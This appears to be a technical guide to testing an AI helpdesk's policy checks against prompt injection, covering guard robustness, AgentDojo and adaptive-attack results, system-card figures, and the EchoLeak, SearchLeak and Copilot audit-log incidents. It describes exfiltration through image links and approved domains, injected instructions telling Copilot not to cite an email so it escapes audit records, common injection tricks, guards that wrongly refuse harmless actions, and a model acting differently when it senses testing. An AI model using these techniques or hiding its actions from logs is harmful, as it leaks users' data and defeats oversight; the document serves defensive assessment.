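Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested whether eleven guards changed their verdicts when the same action was written in a different form. They took recorded steps from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and used a program to rewrite each proposed action as Python code and as a shell command. The program then converted every result back to confirm that the tool and arguments were identical. The researchers also measured how often verdicts changed after a meaningless edit, such as an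 extra space, and subtracted that noise from the changes they counted.

The error rates of the strongest general-purpose models moved by at most 3.4 percentage points. On AgentDojo, four of the five guards built specially for agents blocked 21 to 47 percentage points more of the harmless actions when those actions appeared as shell commands. TS-Guard, for example, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless actions to 29%. The fifth guard, StepGuard, barely changed.

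Three of the four unstable guards normally judge whole runs or plans, and they had performed poorly even on the original format. Of the two guards designed to judge single steps, only one was unstable, and two guards are too few to show what makes a guard stable. A forty-line program that converted the commands back to JSON eliminated the effect. It worked because the researchers had written the commands in one tidy style, and it would not handle every program an agent might write.

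Most of the new errors were unnecessary refusals, which matter for security because they give staff a reason to switch a guard off. The shop's engineer switched off its check in March to clear a backlog, and might do the same with a guard that blocks a quarter of ordinary refunds. The shop should test a guard on requests in the form its own assistant produces, including plenty of legitimate ones.

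### The contents of a test report

An assessor who didn't watch the tests needs a report detailed enough to repeat them. It should contain:

- the policy version, the software version, and the fail mode at each enforcement point
- every case, with the expected result and the date somebody wrote it down
- the verdict, reason, effect and decision record for each case, along with the request that reached the policy check
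- every rule that no case tested at a given enforcement point, and why
- every failure, what the shop changed in response, and the result of the retest
- the surviving mutants, with an explanation for each
- the names of those who built the system, wrote the cases and chose the faults

Version details are easy to get wrong when developers keep changing the software. Jing computes a hash of the policy gate's files and prints it with each result, so readers can see which results belong to the same version. A retest should cover every case, because repairing one rule can break another. How often the organization has to test depends on the standards it follows, but a new policy version or enforcement point immediately makes the old report incomplete.

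The number of passed tests can make a result look more precise than it is. In the study of crashes, the log contained all 125,112 decisions that clients received. Shaw calculates that a simple statistical formula would put the chance of a missing record below 2.4 in 100,000, but rejects the figure because the formula assumes independent trials. The danger is concentrated in the fraction of a second around a crash, and most types of fault occurred only five times. A vendor who advertises 100,000 passed tests should be able to say how many different situations they covered.

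Mellafe Zuvic reports that ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate requests. Ten requests are too few to show that wrongful refusals are rare. A check that wrongly refused one legitimate request in ten would still accept all ten requests in a random set about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The assessor should also be able to recompute the results. Shaw published the raw data from the four-point study and a script that rechecks every figure in about five seconds. Oathpost's source code was not yet public, so outsiders could verify the arithmetic but couldn't repeat the experiments.

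### A correctly enforced policy can still be wrong

All these tests assume the policy is correct. If the shop meant to set the refund limit at £100 but somebody typed £1,000, a tester who copied the expected results from the policy file would miss the error.

Translating a written policy into rules introduces subtler mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to do this for two customer-service benchmarks, one airline and one retail. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because they could not have worked. For example, an instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that did the authenticating. A conformance test based on that rule would have confirmed that it blocked those tools without revealing the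 mistake.

Yu and colleagues catch some of the remaining errors by applying the new rules to recorded conversations in which an agent worked without those rules. They count how many calls the rules would have refused in conversations that ended well. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to. The shop could run last month's refunds through a new policy and ask a team leader to look at every decision that changed. This reveals rules that are too strict, but it can miss permissions that are too generous, since an ordinary month may contain no attempt to abuse them.

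In a banking test of 288 attacks, the rules that Yu and colleagues generated blocked every payment to the attacker's account. The remaining failures were eight attacks in which the agent sent the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before. The policy allowed payments to past payees, so the check approved these transfers, and a conformance test would have marked the approvals correct.

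Kodathala points out that a series of calls can do harm even when each one is permitted. Twelve refunds of £90 would all pass the shop's £100 limit per refund and cost it £1,080. The tests can confirm that the check allows each refund, but someone who understands the refund desk has to decide whether the policy also needs a daily limit.

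## Attack trials: what blocked and successful attempts show

Enforcement tests leave out the language model, while attack trials test the complete assistant. Testers plant injected instructions where the assistant can find them, ask it ordinary questions, and record what it does. Vendors usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate doesn't by itself show that the shop's policy check works, because the check may have had little to do with it.

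### Five outcomes of one attempt

Suppose a tester files 300 tickets containing injected instructions, one at a time. Each tells the assistant to email dummy customer records to an address the tester owns. After each, an employee asks a normal question about refunds. The results might be:

| Outcome | Attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | 120 | The search returned other passages |
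| Retrieved and ignored | 150 | The model read the instruction but only answered the employee |
| Call proposed and denied | 24 | The model requested the email and the policy check refused it |
| Call allowed but failed | 4 | The check allowed the email, but the mail server rejected it |
| Attack succeeded | 2 | The email arrived |

In 270 of the 300 attempts, no forbidden email reached the policy check. The check denied 24 of the 30 that did reach it, and only these denials show it working. It let the other six through, but a mail server fault stopped four of them. The attack success rate is therefore 2 in 300, or 0.7%, even though the check passed 20% of the forbidden emails that reached it.

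The success rate is a product of four rates, where the bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(proposed | retrieved) × P(allowed | proposed) × P(completed | allowed)

= 180/300 × 30/180 × 6/30 × 2/6 = 2/300

Any of these rates can change while the others stay the same. If the shop installs a model that proposes the email in half of the runs where it reads the ticket, 90 forbidden emails will reach the check instead of 30. If the other rates hold, about six will arrive, three times as many as before, even though the check is the same. A stranger can raise the retrieval rate just as easily by copying the wording of common questions.

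"Retrieved and ignored" is the easiest outcome to assign wrongly. A reviewer who sees no tool call may choose it even though the attack succeeded by getting the model to put the data in an image link in its reply. If a filter removed the injected passage before it reached the model, the attempt tested the filter rather than the model, so the tester should count it separately.

Narisetty and colleagues describe a case from a trial in simulated office software. The user asked how many appointments were on the calendar for a certain day. One calendar entry contained an instruction to forward a security code and then delete the email it came from. The agent fetched the calendar, including the instruction, and reported three appointments. Every attack on the office tasks failed, with or without a defence, so the results on those tasks can't establish whether the defence under test worked.

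### The trace of a blocked attempt and of a successful one

An attack trace links the records of one attempt, from the planted text to its final effect or its blocking. Here are two from the shop's trial, with the provenance and decision records cut down to a line each:

| Part of the trace | Blocked attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Ticket 51007, filed 4 May, 09:02 | Ticket 51044, filed 4 May, 11:40 |
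| Retrieval | Run 7310, third of five passages | Run 7352, first of five passages |
| Ticket open on screen | Another customer's | The tester's own |
| Model | Name and version that answered | Name and version that answered |
| Proposed call | Email dummy records to the tester | Email dummy records to the tester |
| Decision record | Deny: recipient is not the customer | Allow: all rules passed |
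| Effect | Mail server holds no message from this run | Mail server delivered eight dummy records at 11:52 |
| Employee's question | Answered correctly | Answered correctly |

The proposed calls are identical. A reviewer can see from the line about the open ticket that the policy check applied its rule correctly and that the fault lies in the rule. Without that line, the reviewer would probably look for a bug in the check.

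The trace of a blocked attempt has to continue to the end of the run. In AGATE's mailbox trial, a trace that stopped at the denial would have left out the rewritten request that got through. The trace also needs the mail server's own records, in case a message bypassed the check. For a successful attempt, the tester should also keep the failed versions that came before it, because an attack that worked on the first try poses a different risk from one that took 200 tries.

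The trace should include the model's name because the model that answers isn't always the one the shop chose. Some vendors pass requests to a second model when their safety filters stop the first from handling them. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in the trials Anthropic published for its September 2026 models ran on such a fallback model. A shop that recorded only the model in its configuration would attribute those attacks to the wrong model.

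### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Researchers measured CaMeL, FIDES and Progent on AgentDojo, so its design affects how far an assessor can rely on their figures. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave each of their four simulated environments a set of tools and a stored state, such as an inbox and a calendar. A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is an attacker's goal. Placeholders in emails, files and web pages mark where the attack text goes. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives, for office, Slack, travel and banking in turn,

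40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations in AgentDojo, so a vendor quoting an AgentDojo score should name the version.

Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary code to check whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the environment afterwards, for example to see whether an email was sent. They decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three numbers: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack with no harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved. The second number is low when a defence stops attacks by making the agent abandon the user's task.

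The attack success rate counts an ignored instruction, a denied call and a failed call all as zero, so it doesn't separate the outcomes in the shop's table. AgentDojo also puts the attack text in places the agent needs to read for its task, so the scores provide little evidence about whether a search over thousands of tickets would have found it.

An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent was too weak to do what the attacker wanted. In the 2024 trials, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often followed the injected instruction but failed to carry it out. AgentDojo therefore lets testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. The small model that Narisetty and colleagues tested could achieve only three of the six goals in the office software even when asked directly.

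The main problem with such trials is that developers can see the attacks before they build the defence. A filter that deletes any passage containing a benchmark's stock phrase would score perfectly but miss the same instruction worded differently. Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw this and made it easy to add new attacks, including attacks designed around a particular defence. But Narisetty and colleagues found that the headline results for policy checks and similar defences still came mostly from fixed sets of attacks.

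### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, two aimed mainly at jailbreaking and the rest at prompt injection. It used adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted using knowledge of the defence. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

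The attacks all repeated the same loop of writing candidate texts, trying them on the defended system, scoring the results, and using the scores to write better candidates. Some versions trained a language model to produce attacks, and others had one mutate the most promising texts over many generations. In another version, more than 500 people wrote the attacks in an online competition.

Prompt-based defences did badly against the adaptive search. One marks off part of the model's input with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training a model on known attacks worked no better. For one such model, MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, but the adaptive search succeeded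 96% of the time.

The four detectors, which scan text for signs of injection, included a commercial product from Google. Three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office procedure, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of genuine mail. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without details of how it works and 95% of the time with them.

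These rates come from a threat model that favours attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they gave the search each detector's confidence score, which a stranger filing tickets at the shop wouldn't see. A stranger who can buy the same detector could still practise on it beforehand. The trials tested whether the defences could be broken and did not measure how much work it would take. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the rates with one another, because the trials followed different procedures.

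None of the twelve was a policy check, so the results don't show how a well-built one would perform. They are a reason to distrust a high count of ignored instructions or a filter's score.

People remain useful as attackers. On a subset of the trials, the human competitors together broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%. Several hundred people were compared with one program, so the result is better evidence of the value of variety than of individual skill. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a trial can never prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

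"Adaptive" can describe attackers who know how the defence works or attackers who keep revising their text after watching the target respond, and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A demanding trial uses attackers who do both. Vendors can exploit the ambiguity, because a tester could call a trial adaptive after reading the shop's rules and filing one clever ticket, or after revising a ticket 250 times without knowing the rules at all.

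### An adaptive trial of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive trial on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote and updated Progent's rules. The researchers took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and ran the trial three times.

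The adaptive attack targeted Progent's drafting of policy changes, the part that relies on a language model. Progent was running in a mode that let its policy expand. The planted text described the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, in an attempt to get the model to add it to the permitted calls.

| Attack success | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
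|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth of its undefended level, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Progent's developers had reported success rates between 0.5% and 4.2% under their adaptive attacks, using the stronger GPT-4o. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent but lower all three means by a third. Without those tasks, the mean success rate is about 39% with no defence, and with Progent it is about 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

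The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording meant for the drafting model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, fewer harmful calls reached Progent, and its rules did not cause the drop from 4.2% to 2.6%. Counts of proposed and denied calls, like those in the shop's table, could show whether this happened, which the success rates can't.

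Part of the protection might also come from the agent doing less overall. With Progent on, the share of Slack tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The banking results are better evidence, because attack success fell from 19.0% to 1.9% while the agent completed 31.9% of tasks both with and without Progent. The defended runs needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

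The three runs varied little, which shows only that the results are repeatable. The runs used the same tasks and attack text, with the model's randomness set to zero, so running them three times did not triple the evidence. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company is building a defence of the same general type, call the trial one small data point with a weak model and a single attack template. They name two attacks they did not try: one that a program optimises using the model's internals, and one that achieves its goal entirely through permitted actions. The shop's successful trace is an example of the second, and no improvement in enforcement would stop it.

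They also list what a fuller trial of a policy check should attempt. At the shop, testers who had read the policy would try to plant text in a field that the labelling rules treat as trusted, word a request so that a team leader approves it, and infer private facts by seeing which actions the check refuses. The testers would count both successful attacks and how often the system asked a person for approval, since a check that refers everything to a tired team leader can have a low attack success rate for a while.

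### Injection figures in system cards

Model developers also run trials and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Attack success rates were already low in the July figures for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. They never succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser.

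| Claude model | Setting | One attempt | Many attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 2.0% after 15 | The Decoder |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General injection test | about 0.1% | 4.8% after 100 | *Section 8* |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
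| Opus 4.5, 2025 | Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | The Decoder |

The setting can affect an attack's success more than the model does. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model used a graphical interface by viewing the screen and clicking. Additional safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The shop's assistant reads tickets and calls tools, so neither setting is a close match, and a vendor's coding figure doesn't show how well the assistant would resist attacks.

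Progress over these months was still considerable. In browser trials, attackers broke Opus 4.6 in about 80% of environments and Mythos Preview in one of 148, according to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the Mythos Preview card. But the rows in the table aren't fully comparable, because attack methods, scenarios and numbers of attempts changed. Anthropic also says in its card for Sonnet 5 that it assessed injection partly with a new benchmark. Sources can even describe the same test differently. Narisetty and colleagues say that the Opus 4.5 figures come from coding environments, while The Decoder presents them as results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, without mentioning coding.

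A system card's summary can also be more favorable than its detailed results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection and that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the attack success rate against Mythos 5 was 2.6% after 15 attempts, less than half the rate for Opus 4.8. Because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another, a buyer needs the results for each setting.

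Comparing models fairly requires holding everything else fixed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in the same four AgentDojo environments, with the same scoring, to see whether comparisons between them still hold when the attack text appears in a different place. The shop could run a small comparison of its own by testing two models on its 300 tickets with the same index, tools and policy. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's sense that it was being tested appeared to influence something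 it chose to do.

Attack trials reveal less about the safeguards around a model when the model itself resists injected instructions well. If the shop's model ignores nearly all of them, 300 tickets may not produce any attempts to send a forbidden email, which would leave the policy check untested. The shop can test the check by sending requests to it directly, as in the enforcement tests, or by repeating the trial with a weaker model that follows the injected instructions.

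### What a run of failures proves

Suppose none of the shop's 300 attempts had succeeded. The true success rate *p* could still be above zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The trial therefore rules out, at that level of confidence, success rates above about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. A 1% success rate is not very reassuring when attempts are easy to make, since a stranger who filed a hundred tickets would have a better than even chance of at least one success.

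The bound also depends on which attempts count. If the search found the planted ticket in only 180 runs, the model was tested 180 times and its bound is about 1.7%. If the policy check received 24 forbidden emails and denied all of them, its bound is 12%. That last figure treats the requests as random draws, a poor assumption for a fixed set of rules, and well-chosen direct tests of the check would be more informative. Still, "no successes in 300 attempts" can be weak evidence about one control.

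By the same calculation, no successes in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and one success in 148 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. These results are not evidence that Opus 5 resists browser attacks better than Mythos Preview did.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, and the figures for Opus 4.5 show why. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been an independent draw at 4.7%, the rates would have been

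1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rates grew more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attackers had a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what the trials found. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too, so the match doesn't prove that any scenario is immune. A hundred more attempts or a cleverer attacker might succeed in some of the remaining 37%.

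A single average doesn't show the shop how the risk is spread across tickets. A 4.7% rate might come from a small risk on every kind of ticket or from one kind that fails most of the time. A stranger who finds the weak kind will keep using it. The tester should report successes by scenario and by number of attempts, as well as overall.

### Thousands of attacks, few methods

Attack attempts that reuse the same trick are also not independent. He and colleagues examined this in November 2026, because developers often collect successful attacks, train their model to resist them, and then cite the size of the collection as evidence of its resistance. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the pairs and yielded 4,282 successful attack texts, while PISmith succeeded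 on 69% and yielded 7,132.

He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three methods that neither copy had seen. They reported results for the method that worked best against each copy. Attacks succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 27.5% against the copy trained on the smaller one.

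That is 19 pairs against 11. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team picked the 40 because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages describe known weak spots, not ordinary use. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method, but the gaps were tiny, at 11 pairs against 10, 8 against 6 and, in the reverse direction, 5 against 6. The trial shows that a bigger collection need not produce a safer model, but it is too small to show that bigger collections usually do harm.

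He and colleagues attribute this to the tools finding a few tricks that worked and then repeatedly rewording them. One common trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is already complete, and another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's task list. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but those features respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool satisfied its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

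To count tricks instead of wordings, the team had a language model describe how each successful text diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a list of numbers *x* and looked for a small set of basic methods *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ such that every description is roughly a mixture of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *γ*₁*d*₁ + … + *γ*ₖ*d*ₖ, with most of the *γ* equal to zero

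A language model then graded how fully those methods explained attacks from a separate source, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept discovering new methods, this score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after about the first fifty training steps. The team's own tool, PIPETTE, which is rewarded for methods missing from its list, reached about 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours PIPETTE because its reward uses the same kind of score and a language model does the grading, but this bias less easily explains why the other two tools' scores stopped rising.

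PIPETTE also shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks almost never worked on the small models trained with it, but attackers who revised their texts over about 250 attempts still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

If the shop's 300 tickets were thirty rewordings of each of ten tricks, and rewording made no difference to the outcome, the trial would amount to only ten attempts. With no successes, the upper bound on the success rate would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, instead of 1%. The right bound is probably between the two, because wording sometimes matters. A vendor who advertises thousands of blocked attacks should be able to say how many different methods the attacks used, who grouped them, and how many attempts were made with each method. Even then, the bound covers only methods like those in the trial, and an attacker could use a new one.

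## Incidents and what the records showed

A company that comes under attack has only the records its systems happened to keep, unlike testers in an attack trial, who know what they planted and can switch on every log beforehand. Case reports can help an assessor judge whether such records would be enough. The best documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's email, calendar and files for the signed-in employee. Researchers found the two attacks described here and reported them to Microsoft. Neither attack has a known victim, so the evidence concerns the traces an attack would have left.

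### EchoLeak, step by step

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that only requires sending an employee an email. The email has no attachment and looks to the employee like an ordinary request, but its text also works as an instruction to Copilot. The wording got past Microsoft's classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions.

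The email's instructions took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved the email. Copilot then read it alongside internal documents and, as instructed, put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Two more safeguards failed. The filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. The page that displayed the answer could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The employee's browser requested an image through Teams, which contacted the attacker's server and sent the data in the request. The employee clicked nothing and saw at most a broken image.

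| Step | Record that would show it | Who held the record | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Mail log and the email itself | The customer | An ordinary message from outside |
| Classifier misses it | Classifier's result | Microsoft | No detection |
| Copilot retrieves it | Copilot's audit record | The customer | The email's identifier, if the record was complete |
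| Copilot writes the answer | Stored text of the answer | The customer | An image address containing company data |
| Browser requests the image | Web traffic log | The customer, if it kept one | A request to a Microsoft domain |
| Teams fetches the address | Log of the Teams service | Microsoft | The attacker's address and the data |
| Data arrives | Web server log | The attacker | The data |

The right-hand columns are inferences from how the attack worked and from Microsoft's current documentation, because no victim's logs are available to check them. If the inferences are right, the customer's best evidence was the stored answer, but somebody would have needed a reason to open it. The sources cited in the answer would not have helped, because the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

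Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. When it disclosed the flaw on 11 June, it said that customers did not need to take any action and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting it. Microsoft was better placed than any customer to check for exploitation because it ran the Teams service. An assessor who relies on such a statement should still ask which logs Microsoft searched and how far back they went.

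### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis researchers got data out through a different Microsoft service in much the same way. Their report, *SearchLeak* (2026), describes an attack that starts with a link to Microsoft's real Copilot search page. The attacker puts instructions in the part of the address that normally holds the search terms. If an employee clicks the link, Copilot searches their mailbox and puts what it finds, such as a subject line containing a login code, into the address of an image.

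Copilot turned such images into harmless text only after it had finished the answer, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. That request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

In this attack, the instruction arrived as the employee's own query and everything Copilot retrieved was genuine, so even a perfect log of retrieved passages would not have exposed it. FIDES would also have treated the instruction as trusted, because it came as a user message. The useful evidence is in the customer's web and mail logs, which could show the link. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search URLs that contain HTML tags or instructions to put data into image URLs. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* also recommends looking for unusual connections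 to Bing's image service, and says there were no reports of active exploitation. Operators could make such attacks easier to investigate by recording whether the employee typed a query or a link supplied it.

Severity ratings don't reliably show which of these flaws deserves attention. Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, but its numerical score was 6.5 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026).

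Both attacks depended on ordinary parts of the product: a link filter, a browser that loads images early and a list of approved domains. AgentDojo doesn't simulate the screen on which the employee reads the answer, so a model could score well on it even if the product using that model leaks data. The helpdesk's testers should therefore run their attacks through the same window the shop's staff use, with image loading switched on.

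### File access missing from the audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was trying to make Copilot produce audit entries so he could test a new product, but some of the entries he expected did not appear. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file, Copilot normally logged that it had accessed the file. If the employee also asked Copilot not to link to the file, that record was missing. Korman found that this worked on any file and could also happen by chance.

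Korman reported the defect to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracker still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would follow on 17 August. It declined to give the defect a CVE number, the identifier the industry uses to catalogue security flaws. It first explained that customers had no action to take, and then that it had rated the defect "important" and not "critical". On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers.

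Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the defect a year before Korman's report. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported from the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 that Bargury said attackers could use Copilot to take data "without producing logs".

The details of Microsoft's conduct come mainly from Korman, who was annoyed by it. The defect itself has more support, since Bargury had found it separately and Microsoft fixed it. Organisations that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have gaps in their logs without knowing it. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. An investigator who found no entry for a file could wrongly conclude that the employee had never used Copilot to read it.

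Korman doesn't explain the cause, but the pattern suggests that Copilot's software built its list of files from the links in the answer instead of recording each file as Copilot opened it. If so, the log lists only the files Copilot cited, even if it opened others. Anyone who can tell the model what to cite, including a stranger whose text the model retrieves, can then keep files out of the log.

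EchoLeak may have benefited from this defect. Its email told Copilot not to mention the email, which resembles the request that removed files from Korman's log. EchoLeak also worked during the months between Bargury's talk and the fix. Korman described files, so it is uncertain whether an email would also have been missing from the log. If so, the customer would have had no audit record connecting the planted email to Copilot's answer.

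*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a test after the fix in which Copilot was asked to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record named the files that Copilot had consulted. The test used a single prompt, but an assessor can easily repeat it with different wordings, on emails as well as files, and after updates.

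The monitoring company Datadog found that some administrative actions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, produced no log entries even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. An assessor who needs to know when somebody changed an agent should make a harmless change and check for the entry rather than rely on the documentation.

### The fields of Copilot's audit record

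Microsoft documents an audit record that identifies the user, the time and the application, and adds these details:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| AccessedResources | Each file, email or other item that Copilot used, with its identifier, name, location, type, sensitivity label and the action taken, such as read or modify |
| Status and PolicyDetails, for each item | Whether the action succeeded, and which policy blocked or restricted it |
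| XPIADetected, for each item | Whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in it |
| Messages | Identifiers of the prompt and the answers, with a flag for a detected jailbreak attempt |
| Contexts | The document, chat or meeting the user had open |
| AISystemPlugin | Extensions in use, including web search |
| Agent and model details | Names and versions |

XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect injection. The XPIA flag is helpful when it is true, because it identifies a particular email or file, but a value of false means only that the detector found nothing. The classifier missed the EchoLeak email, so a flag based on its result would have been false. The flag also doesn't show whether Copilot followed the injected instruction.

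The record identifies the document but not the passage Copilot read, and it doesn't contain the conversation. TechInformed quotes Microsoft's guide for investigators, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", and reports that the guide directs them to two other Microsoft products for the content. For an attack like EchoLeak, the retrieved email and the image address would therefore be in different places, possibly with different retention periods and access rights, so an assessor should ask for both.

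Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from December 2023, in which a user worked with Copilot in Word while a document about elephants was open. The list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears only under Contexts, so an investigator who searched only that list would miss it. The schema on that page also has no flag for injection, so an assessor should export a record from the customer's own system to see which fields it contains.

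Searching for ordinary file events would not have helped Korman either. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for a user opening a file. Korman considers this correct, since the user did not open the file directly. But a company's existing alerts for unusual file access may need new rules to cover Copilot.

### Injected instructions on the open web

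Researchers can count the instructions planted for AI systems on public web pages, whereas reports of flaws don't show how often anyone plants them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They checked the matches and discarded more than half, because tutorials and news articles about injection contain the same phrases. This left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

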